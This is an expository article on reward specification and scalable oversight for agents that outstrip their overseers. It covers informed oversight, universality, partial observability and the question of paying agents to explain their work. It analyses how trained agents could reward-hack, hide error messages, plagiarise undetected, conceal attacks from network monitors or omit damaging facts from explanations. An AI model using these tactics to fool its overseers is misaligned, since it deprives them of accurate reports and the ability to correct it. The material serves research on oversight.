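# Reward specification for reinforcement learning agents when the overseer is less capable than the agent

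## The agent, the overseer and the reward

Reward specification means deciding how to score the behaviour of a system trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number rating how well it did, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers in future. Developers have used this method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, and they also use it to turn language models into assistants. Games come with a score, but for most other work somebody has to decide what earns a high number. The system then learns to do whatever earns it, even if nobody wanted that behaviour.

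Specifying a reward becomes harder when the agent is better at the work than the overseer who scores it. Researchers often call this the problem of scalable oversight, and for years they discussed it mostly in theory. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives an example that is now close to ordinary practice. A model writes millions of lines of code that are too complicated for people to parse, and people must still find out whether the model is doing what they intended.

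### Episodes, transcripts and policies

The agent is the system being trained, and the overseer is the person, model or team whose judgement determines its reward. Training proceeds in episodes, which are self-contained runs of the task, such as a game, an evening's cleaning or a request to fix a bug. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, an error message) and takes an action (a motor movement, a keystroke). It chooses actions according to its policy, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines as a mapping from the history of past observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The transcript, usually written τ, is the full record of what the agent observed and did in an episode.

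An evaluation turns the transcript into a reward r(τ), a number between 0 and 1. Many systems sum rewards given at each step, but one number per episode is enough to state the problem. Training shifts the policy so that transcripts with high rewards become more probable. Perfect training would produce the policy with the highest expected reward, E[r(τ)], averaged over the episodes that policy might produce.

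The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by a goal comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a suitable reward exists. If the agent is rewarded only when its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves acceptably, a perfectly trained agent will stay within that set. But to use this reward, somebody would have to recognise which histories are acceptable, which is the original difficulty.

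### Reward and true utility

The true utility of a transcript, U(τ), is how good the behaviour was by the user's standards. Nobody can observe it directly, so training uses a substitute measurement, the reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, and it might respond by disabling its own vision so that it finds none. Suppose the reward is 1 on evenings when the robot's camera detects no mess and 0 otherwise, and that a robot that leaves its camera uncovered clears away every mess on nine evenings out of ten. Cleaning then has an expected reward of 0.9, while covering the camera has an expected reward of 1 but a true utility of roughly zero, so training would favour covering the camera. Reward hacking is earning high reward through errors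 in the reward rather than through good behaviour. It requires no ill will from the robot, only a training process that finds the policy with the higher reward.

A reward can also be right for the situations its designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the training scenarios it was written for. In a new scenario, such as unfamiliar terrain, the agent infers which objectives could have led the designer to write that reward and plans cautiously given that uncertainty. The paper's experiments suggest that this reduces some of the harm from badly specified rewards. The method still needs a written reward that is sensible in at least some situations, which nobody has for many tasks.

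### Where rewards come from

Current systems get their rewards from three main sources. With human feedback, people rate or compare the agent's outputs, usually to train a second model that predicts their judgements and supplies the reward. With AI feedback, a language model scores the outputs. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether the output matches a known answer or passes a set of tests.

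Verifiable rewards are inexpensive to compute and avoid the fatigue and flattery of human raters, but they cover fewer tasks than they first appear to. Leike and colleagues point out that tasks from answering emails to running a business come with no reward function, because the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have a measurable outcome, from "fuzzier" ones, such as scoping a research project. Other tasks without a mechanical check include giving medical advice to a particular patient, writing an original story, and judging whether a contract is fair. Software is only partly checkable, because tests can show that a program returns the right outputs on the cases tried but not that the next engineer will be able to maintain it. Where there is no mechanical check, the reward depends on somebody's judgement.

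### The reward engineering problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-authored *Concrete Problems*, stated the problem precisely in May 2016. An agent A interacts with an environment and produces a transcript τ. An evaluation assigns τ a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A to maximise that reward. The designers also have another agent, H, which is smarter than A and makes good decisions. To evaluate τ, they may call on H any number of times and use any other available tools. The problem is how to carry out the evaluation so that A's optimal strategy is also to make good decisions.

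Christiano called this the reward engineering problem and credited the name to Daniel Dewey. In an earlier note, *Reward engineering*, he had used the term more loosely for the practice of replacing an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient proxy that is itself a machine-learning system.

The 2016 version gives the designers a lot of leeway. H, the overseer, may spend a year on a single transcript. The "other tools" could include a second model trained to spot suspicious behaviour, or a way of looking at how A computed its action. Christiano accepted that such an evaluation might be too resource-intensive to run, and left that problem to methods that let an agent learn from a few evaluated episodes and to special precautions against catastrophes. This leaves only the question of whether the agent has the right incentives. Even so, Christiano thought that unless this question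 was solved in practice, reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce robustly beneficial agents.

### Copying the overseer, or inferring what it wants

If H already makes good decisions, the designers could skip the scoring and have A copy H, which is called imitation learning. Christiano's *Against mimicry* explains that this is attractive because an agent that only does what its user would do will not try to take over the world unless the user would.

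Training an agent to imitate its overseer can go wrong when the agent cannot do what the overseer does. In Christiano's 2016 example, the task is to build a tower of blocks. The overseer stacks quickly, and the tower stands 99% of the time. The agent is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it stacks quickly, so it should stack slowly. But the overseer never stacks slowly, so the agent has no example of that to imitate. It is more likely to learn to stack quickly and fail, because the overseer does that 1% of the time.

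*Against mimicry* gives a version of the example with simple arithmetic. A human stacks the blocks in about three seconds on 95% of trials and drops them on the other 5%. A robot can drop blocks just as a human does, but it can succeed only by taking ten seconds. Let s be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly and succeeds. The two behave alike only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × (1 − s), so the robot matches the human most often if it always fails. Always failing also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the human's, the divergence is about 3 if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks slowly.

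The overseer could demonstrate a slower method, but finding one within the agent's reach may be harder than doing the job, since it takes a detailed understanding of the agent's limitations. Christiano also suggested "meeting halfway", in which a model trained to tell the overseer from the agent helps the overseer act more like the agent, but he said it was not at all clear that this could work. A more able agent would have less trouble with the blocks but would face the opposite limit, because copying someone less skilled does not teach it to do better than they do. Leike and colleagues note more generally that following demonstrations typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance. A single system may meet both limits because, as Christiano observes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, real systems will probably far outdo people at some things and fall short of them at others.

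Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that the overseer is approximately maximising from transcripts of the overseer's behaviour, then trains the agent on that function. In principle this could help a slow robot, since a reward for standing towers also rewards towers built slowly. But the transcripts may contain little evidence about the trade-offs the agent faces. An overseer who always builds a perfect tower quickly never reveals how much speed a steadier tower is worth, or whether a short stable tower is better than a tall shaky one. The designers could ask the overseer directly, but they would then need a model of how the answers relate to the overseer's actual goals, which nobody can observe.

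A more basic obstacle is that a program that learns a reward function from transcripts becomes an overseer itself when it uses that function to score the agent's actions. The agent can then exploit any mistake the program makes in judging a transcript. Christiano concluded that direct scoring looked more promising than inverse reinforcement learning unless someone found a way around this problem.

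The case for scoring depends on evaluating an outcome being easier than producing the right behaviour, which Leike and colleagues explicitly assume is true of many tasks. Where it is true, overseers can train agents to do things the overseers could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, but they expect evaluation to become easier again if the agent has to explain its answer. Christiano worries that some work is easier to produce than to check. The standard example is a copied picture passed off as original.

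### Less skilled, less informed, short of time

To call an overseer "less capable" than an agent can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

An overseer may be less skilled than the agent and unable to judge its work even with all the facts and plenty of time. No human would have recommended Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, yet it changed the course of the game in AlphaGo's favor. An overseer scoring each move by human standards would have given it a low score and trained the program not to play such moves. In Go, the final result corrects this error. An overseer judging a research plan or a foreign policy may wait decades for a result, or never get one that shows whether the plan or policy was good.

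An overseer may be less informed than the agent. The agent knows what it looked at, which options it rejected and what it learned from millions of earlier episodes, while the overseer sees only the finished product. *Informed oversight*, another of Christiano's notes, argues that an overseer's superior intelligence does not close this gap, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing an action that the overseer never has. For example, a brilliant accountant can miss a fraud that the clerk who committed it could easily describe.

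The overseer may also be short of time. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate source of accidents, in which the designer has a way of evaluating the true objective but can use it only occasionally. In their example, a robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking everyone in the office whether they had lost something would settle each case, but people would not put up with it every evening. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), on the use of AI in AI research, similarly divides the capacity for oversight into the ability to understand the work and the resources to exercise control, such as staff and monitoring tools. It adds that companies may not use the capacity they have, either to save money or out of negligence.

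More staff help an overseer who lacks time, and access to the agent's workings helps one who lacks information. A lack of skill has no such direct remedy. Shortages of time and information also tend to turn into shortages of skill. For example, an overseer who receives a complete record of the agent's reasoning still has to be able to follow it.

### When the overseer is no longer smarter

The 2016 statement assumes a smarter overseer and allows unlimited calls to H, so the overseer lacks neither skill nor time. The overseer can still lack information that the agent has, and even with only that gap left, Christiano found no method of evaluation that clearly worked. Christiano planned to build the overseer up during training, starting with a human who is ahead of a weak system and later takes copies of that system as assistants. The assumption of a smarter overseer is therefore about this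 team rather than unaided people. Whether such a team stays ahead of the agent is an open question, so it matters how much of the problem depends on that assumption.

Quite a lot depends on the assumption that the overseer, H, is smarter than the agent. Christiano's main remedy for missing information was to let H see how the agent arrived at its action, or to have the agent explain it, which assumes that H can understand what it is shown. Christiano also hoped that the agent could exploit H's biases only while H didn't know how the agent chose its action, and called this especially plausible because H was smarter. Both arguments weaken if H is less capable than the agent. H's decisions also stop being a standard that the agent should meet, since the agent may be right where H is wrong.

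One response is to have people judge something smaller. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when human reviewers can no longer assess every change an AI makes to a program, they assess the decisions and contracts that machines then check the changes against. The decisions and contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. The paper also separates ability from authority. An agent that predicts a decision's results more accurately than the engineers do may still have no right to make that decision. This fits the definition of true utility, which is the user's to set however clever the agent becomes. But the proposal needs a mechanical step from decision to change, so it suits software better than most work.

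*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) challenges the part that such a proposal leaves to people. When the gap in ability is very large, the agent may be the only one able to tell whether the overseer's metrics still track the overseer's values. The overseer needs good metrics to check the agent but lacks the ability to check the metrics. This regress is real when the gap is that large, but with a smaller gap, an overseer can still compare some metrics with results that anyone can see.

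Researchers study the milder case by using a small model in place of the human. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, and researchers test whether the stronger model outperforms its teacher. The student learns from labels rather than rewards, but its teacher is still less capable than it is. Researchers measure the result by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on the teacher's labels scores 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels would score 80%, the performance gap recovered is 0.5.

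*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the technical account of the Anthropic study. The study used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days inventing their own methods and recovered 0.97. The copies' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but when the team tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise.

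A weak teacher's labels can sometimes draw out most of what a stronger student can do. This result is less encouraging when the agent is more skilled than any human. The copies of Claude could improve their methods because a server held the correct answers and scored every attempt, but the overseer of such an agent has no server like that.

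## When an overseer's estimate is a safe thing to maximise

An overseer with no stored set of right answers can only estimate how good an action was. Errors in the estimate that the agent can foresee can lead to reward hacking, while those it cannot foresee do little harm on average because it cannot steer towards them. Informed oversight is an attempt to remove the foreseeable errors by using an overseer who knows everything the agent knows that is relevant to the quality of its action.

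### The information condition

Suppose the agent must choose an action a. Write I_A for what the agent knows when it chooses and I_H for what the overseer knows when scoring. The overseer sets the reward equal to its own expectation of true utility:

r(a) = E[U(a) | I_H]

The agent cannot see the score in advance, so the best it can do is maximise its expectation of the score, E[r(a) | I_A]. Assume that both start from the same prior beliefs and that I_H includes everything in I_A. A standard result in probability, the law of iterated expectations, then applies. It holds that a person's best guess at a better-informed person's estimate is the same as their own best guess at the quantity itself. A patient who expects a specialist to put the chance of recovery at 80%, for instance, should already put it at 80%. For the agent this gives

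E[r(a) | I_A] = E[ E[U(a) | I_H] | I_A ] = E[U(a) | I_A].

The equation holds for every action, so the action with the highest expected score is also the one the agent expects to be best for the user. This is true even if the agent does not care about the user, and even if the overseer knows far more than the agent.

*Informed oversight* describes such a score as an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary. If the overseer scored every action 0.1 too high, the ranking of actions would stay the same, and so would the agent's choice. The harmful errors are those that the agent can predict and that differ between actions.

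A small example shows how much utility can fall when the overseer is missing one fact. An agent can repair a program with a slow rewrite, which has a true utility of 0.7, or with a quick patch. The patch works 80% of the time, with a utility of 1, and otherwise corrupts the user's data, with a utility of 0. The agent tests the patch before choosing which repair to submit. If the overseer sees the test result, it gives the patch 1 after a pass and 0 after a failure. The agent therefore submits the patch when it passes and the rewrite when it fails, so average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94.

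Now suppose the overseer does not see the test result, so it scores the patch 0.8 and the rewrite 0.7 whatever happened in the test. The agent submits the patch every time, even when it knows that the patch will corrupt the data, and average utility drops to 0.8. The overseer's scores are still perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the submitted patches work, so accuracy on average is not enough to make an estimate safe to maximise.

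### Why a smarter overseer can know less

An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail this condition. In Christiano's best-known example, a user asks an agent for an original story, and the agent plagiarises one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a better writer and critic than the agent, but to detect the plagiarism it would have to compare the story with every book the agent might have used. The agent needed only one book, and it knows that it copied the story.

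If the overseer believes that 1% of stories are copied but can't tell which, it will treat a copied story as 99% likely to be original, just as it would an honest story of the same quality. Copying may even get a higher reward than honest work, since a published author may write better prose than the agent can.

*Informed oversight* describes other cases in which the agent learns about an action in the process of choosing it. In one, the agent must fill in part of a sudoku grid so that it fits some complete solution. The agent solves the puzzle and submits a few squares. The overseer can find solutions too, but most of them don't match the agent's squares, so it cannot tell whether those squares can be extended to a complete solution. In another, the user wants cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. The overseer cannot tell which pictures contain one, so it has to give both kinds the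 same score.

Christiano also reduced the difficulty to a toy model from query complexity, a branch of computer science that measures work by how many times a program queries a black box. Here the black box is an oracle, O, which returns a fixed but random-looking string for each input string. Nobody can work backwards from an output to its input, so the only way to learn about O is to query it.

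Suppose the agent is given a string z and must return a string y. The true utility U is 0 if y equals O(zxx) for some string x, where O(zxx) is the oracle's output for z followed by x twice, and 1 otherwise. A well-behaved agent returns a long random string, which almost certainly has utility 1. A cheating agent picks some x, queries the oracle once and returns O(zxx).

To the overseer, both answers look like random strings. It can expose the cheat only by trying one x after another until the outputs match, and a 40-bit x has about a trillion possible values. An overseer that could make a million queries for each one the agent makes would still catch the cheat only about once in a million attempts. The two answers therefore earn practically the same reward, although their true utilities are as far apart as they can be. Training therefore doesn't favour the honest answer, and if cheating is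 even slightly easier, or more attractive for some other reason, the agent will probably learn to cheat.

The problem would be much easier if the rule were reversed and only answers of the form O(zxx) were good, because the agent could hand over its x and the overseer could check it with one query. Rewarding agents for such explanations works best when good behaviour has a short proof. Under the original rule, there is no short proof that a random string is not of the form O(zxx). Only bad answers have a short proof of what they are, and an agent that gives one has no reason to supply the proof. In a comment on *Informed oversight*, Christiano observed that realistic cases have arguments on both sides and that the difficulty is to elicit the negative ones. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty large enough to make up for rare detection.

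Training on such scores also changes which mistakes remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation pressure on AI agents doing alignment research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose there are ten kinds of mistake, all equally common at first, and a reviewer can recognise nine of them, so the reviewer misses a tenth of all mistakes. Training against the reviewer's scores removes those nine kinds, which leaves fewer mistakes in the work, but the reviewer misses all of the ones that remain.

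### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written widely on AI safety, asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it did not understand. The agent could attach a short justification as a hint. This rule would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but Dai thought that was acceptable, since Christiano already planned to build stronger systems out of many copies of the agent.

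Christiano's main reply was about competitiveness, the requirement that a safely trained agent be about as capable and cheap as one trained without the safeguards. Some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and Christiano thought it plausible that exploiting such regularities is an important part of acting intelligently. An overseer who rejects these actions gives up their benefits. A team of copies might eventually work out the reasons, but only once the agent was much more capable, and by then it could be finding actions that worked for even more obscure reasons.

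Christiano's example is an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer can see every bit that crosses the network and still not know which bits belong to an attack. The agent, trained on a large record of past attacks, may have learned that some odd configuration stops them. An overseer who insists on understanding the configuration before allowing it will have a less secure network than a rival who does not. But if the overseer rewards the agent whenever no attack is visible, the agent can earn the reward by hiding attacks.

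Dai then proposed a less strict rule, under which the overseer could ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. The overseer would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences it had not foreseen, but this also happens when people make their own decisions. Christiano answered that people who devise a sophisticated plan usually know why it works, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. Training is a very powerful search, so it can find an action that looks good to the overseer but is bad for reasons the overseer would never come across.

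Christiano and Dai did not settle one part of their dispute. Christiano granted that overseers often approve an action because similar actions turned out well before, and that an overseer who never reasoned this way would be uncompetitive. Dai pointed out that people who reason this way can fool themselves even without an agent. Someone who tries many ways of protecting a network may hit on one that only stops the detector from noticing attacks, and then keep using it because the detector reports none. If so, some of the danger comes from relying on past results and would remain even if the overseer made every decision.

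Refusal therefore seems a sensible rule where an overseer can find the reasons for most good actions, or where nobody is under pressure to match a less careful rival. Its drawbacks grow as the agent becomes more capable relative to the overseer, which is also when the overseer most needs a rule.

Dai also wondered whether the overseer's only disadvantage was memory, since the agent had been trained on a great deal of data that the overseer had never studied. If so, the designers could give the overseer the same data. Christiano doubted that this would be enough, because the overseer might not find all the patterns in the data that the agent had learned through training.

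### Knowing everything a computation knows

This exchange reveals a gap in the information condition, which assumes that both parties immediately see every consequence of their evidence. Real agents and overseers can draw different conclusions from the same data. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what it would mean for an overseer to know everything a computation knows, including what the computation has worked out for itself.

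The definition compares a question-answering system A, such as a team of people with AI assistants, with a computation C, such as the agent or the process that trains it. We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may answer dishonestly or not answer questions at all, so Christiano infers its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program makes a certain move, and we assume it is trying to win, we can infer what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a particular number and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime.

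There are many ways to ascribe beliefs like this, and A has to compete with every reasonable one. Christiano defines "reasonable" only informally, but asks that the method of ascription not do the hard part of working out what is true. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though "yes" is the right answer.

The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate than C about everything, because even true evidence pushes some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano's definition relies on an observer instead. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ those of A, and 𝔼² those ascribed to C. From the observer's point of view, A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

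𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

A dominates C if an observer who learns what both believe will still go by A. In the plagiarism example, let X be 1 if the story is copied and 0 if it is original. The overseer's estimate of X is 0.01 and the agent's is 1. An observer who learned both estimates would go by the agent's, so the overseer does not dominate the agent.

No single system can dominate every computation, because there is always a more complicated one. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, A[C], each ideally only slightly more powerful than the computation C it has to match. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint, for example by sharing the internal values of the neural network it oversees.

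An overseer with this property would give scores that are safe to maximise. Suppose it rewards each action with its expectation of U, and the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ because the reward is higher. Let Φ be the fact that the overseer rates a₁ higher. Dominance then gives

𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[ 𝔼¹[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ ] > 0.

So the observer also expects a₁ to be better, and learning what the agent believes would not change that. This is the same conclusion as in the first derivation, but it now covers what the agent has worked out as well as the evidence the agent has seen.

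The definition is hard for an overseer to meet. Suppose that C searches through many programs, finds one that has predicted well in the past, and uses it to answer new questions. If the program works, A cannot ignore it. Christiano imagines a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people, Alice and Bob, inside. The simulation arguably contains many facts about Alice and Bob, but only as positions of atoms. To recover those facts, A has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects atoms to people. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the simulation, but was more worried about opaque methods that work without an argument that a person could follow.

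Another difficulty is that universality depends on who is judging. If the observer knows some fact that A does not, A is not universal. Dai's example was a random number that the observer has just thought of, which no overseer could know, however capable. Choosing a less knowledgeable observer avoids this but weakens the guarantee, which might then be only that someone who knew little chemistry would expect the AI to behave well. Christiano thought this dependence on an observer was a flaw in the definition and hoped for a better one without it.

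Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected to the step that infers beliefs from behaviour. He had earlier argued that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its actions, even by favouring simple explanations, because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. Inferring beliefs appeared to have the same problem. Christiano's definition partly avoids the objection because A has to match every reasonable set of beliefs rather than a single true one, but somebody still has to decide which sets are reasonable.

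The agent may also know nothing incriminating. The AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger illustrated this by imagining a deceptive agent replaced with a lookup table of its responses to every situation. The table acts just as deceptively but does no reasoning, so it's hard to say that it believes anything. Training could produce something similar by storing harmful responses that happened to score well. *Towards formalizing universality* addresses this by requiring A to dominate the whole process, including the search that selected the agent, which makes the overseer's job much larger.

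Christiano did not claim to have a system that met the definition. He thought none of the practical candidates, which included debates between AI systems with a human judge, was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Many overseers fail the information condition for a simpler reason: they did not see what the agent did. People who rate a chatbot's answer have usually not read the web pages it consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when developers train an agent on such ratings.

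In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world and the overseer sees only some observations, such as a log file. The overseer uses the observations o to form a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of states s that produced them. When comparing two logs, the overseer tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under that belief. The probability of preferring the first is σ(β × d), where d is the first log's expected value minus the second's, σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and β sets how consistently the overseer prefers the log with the higher expected value.

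If the overseer saw everything, enough of these comparisons would determine the true value of every sequence of states up to a constant, and training could find the best policy. When the overseer sees only part, ordinary training maximises J_obs(π), the average value that policy π appears to have, rather than J(π), the average value it actually has.

The overseer can overestimate some runs and underestimate others. Write E⁺(π) for the average overestimate under policy π and E⁻(π) for the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to the truly best policy, π*:

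- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than π*. It looks better while misleading the overseer more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than π*. It corrects the overseer's low opinion at too high a price.

Overjustification has been compared to a PhD student who uses all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser to prove how much work they did in the past week. The adviser ends up well informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

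Lang and colleagues prove that if observations follow deterministically from states, and training settles on a policy that is not truly the best, then that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy that training selects appears at least as good as π* but is actually worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it than for π*. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

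In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also discard any error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another point (the paper does not fix this penalty, but uses 1 in its main experiments). After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

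Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that an overseer who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. A visible failure has a total value of −4. The overseer values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding a failure therefore raises the overseer's estimate by 2 points but lowers the true value by 1, from −4 to −5. The table works out this case and a second one, in which installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure.

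| Policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% success) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to install it with errors visible, but training selects the policy that hides them, which is deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the overseer would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

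When installation rarely succeeds, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which such a suspicious overseer rates very poorly. Training instead selects an agent that attempts an installation with a 90% chance of failure, so that the failure appears in the log and the overseer stops suspecting it. This is overjustification, and Dai's proposal would have the same problem. Marking down whatever the overseer cannot verify will discourage some deception, but it will also reward agents for wasting effort on proof.

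Lang and colleagues checked the predictions in simulation. In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and showing them at exactly the points the theory predicted. The simulation used a formula for the overseer, whose beliefs were known, so it tested the mathematics but not how real people interpret a log that shows no errors.

The overseer could try to infer what it cannot see from the agent's usual behaviour. In the earlier patch example, an overseer who knew that the agent only ever submits patches that pass their tests could safely give every patch full marks. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that apparent and true value are equal if the overseer knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. The overseer would also have to notice every change in the policy as it happened. Otherwise the agent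 could start submitting patches that fail their tests and still get full marks.

The designers could instead correct for the overseer's limited view. If they know what the overseer believes on seeing each log, they can look for values that would explain the overseer's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was not enough to identify the right values.

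This missing information is called ambiguity. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the overseer's choices reveal only an average value for the two outcomes. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with hidden errors, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, would fit all the feedback perfectly and train the agent to hide errors. More comparisons of the same kind cannot rule it out. Without ambiguity, small mistakes about the overseer's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about values.

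Writing down what a person believes about every possible sequence of events is impractical for any complicated task. Lang and colleagues suggested modelling people's expectations about a few features that matter for reward, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops an approach along these lines. It assumes that the value of a run is a weighted sum of its features, and uses ambiguity to measure how much information the feedback contains, given a model of the overseer's beliefs. It also warns that values which looked accurate during learning can become inaccurate when the agent is trained on them, because training shifts its behaviour towards different runs.

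In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing information instead. They add a second model, the monitor, which reads the full transcript and looks for deception that the overseer could not see. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claim and gives the monitor c points for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. The agent's reward is the overseer's score minus λ times the monitor's points, so verified deception reduces the reward by λc.

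With a perfect verifier and a large enough λ, they prove that every equilibrium of this game has an accurate monitor and an honest agent. The penalty must exceed whatever the agent could gain from the overseer's limited view. Perfect scoring puts right and wrong claims at least c points apart, so average errors below c/2 cannot reverse their order. The result therefore also holds for an imperfect verifier whose average error on any claim is below c/2, as long as the penalties remain large enough.

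Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing test. It also raised the rate at which agents completed tasks without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

These results are encouraging for cases like the CUDA installation, where the evidence is in the transcript but the overseer has not read it. The plagiarising agent is harder to catch this way. If it memorised the book earlier in training, the transcript contains the story but no sign of its source. The monitor would have to recognise the book, and the verifier would have to confirm the match.

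## Paying the agent to explain its work

An agent that plagiarises a story may know where the story came from even if the transcript doesn't show it. In the 2016 statement of the reward engineering problem, Christiano suggested asking the agent for an explanation with every action and rewarding explanations that help the overseer score the action. An agent that draws pictures, for example, might have to point out similarities between its picture and the images it trained on. But an honest explanation can lower the score of the action it explains, so the agent has a reason to leave things out.

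### One reward for the action and the explanation

Write x for the situation, y for the action and z for the explanation. The simplest approach is to train the agent to maximise the sum of two terms:

B(x, y, z) + λ · Info(x, y, z)

B is the score the overseer gives the action after reading the explanation. Info measures how much the overseer learned about the action from the explanation, and λ is the weight on Info in the agent's reward.

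Suppose the agent writes stories, z lists the sources it borrowed from, and Info is the number of listed sources that the overseer would not have found alone. The overseer gives an original story 0.7. A borrowed story reads better. It gets 0.8 if the overseer doesn't notice the borrowing, 0.3 if the agent discloses one source, and 0.1 if it discloses five.

| Story | B | Info | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.2 |
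|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Borrowed, no sources listed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Borrowed from one source, listed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Borrowed from five sources, all listed | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

When λ is 0.1, the agent gets the most reward by borrowing and disclosing nothing. When λ is 0.2, it gets the most by borrowing from five works and listing them all, which produces the worst story in the table. The switch happens at λ = 0.14, and no value of λ makes the original story the best choice. The designers could reward the agent for the share of its sources it discloses instead of the number, but the overseer would then have to know how many sources there were.

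### Separate rewards, or a separate explainer

The designers could instead train the action only on B and the explanation only on Info. The explanation's reward would then not fall when it lowered the action's score, and the agent would not earn more reward for choosing an action that gave it more to disclose. If the agent listed every source, the original story would score highest, at 0.7.

Christiano doubted that this would work. An action still scores better when its explanation leaves out something damaging, so training favours bad actions that the agent explains poorly. If one network produces both the action and the explanation, the explanation can draw on what the agent knew, but training for better scores also changes the computation behind the explanation. For example, the agent might learn to reproduce a passage but lose track of its source.

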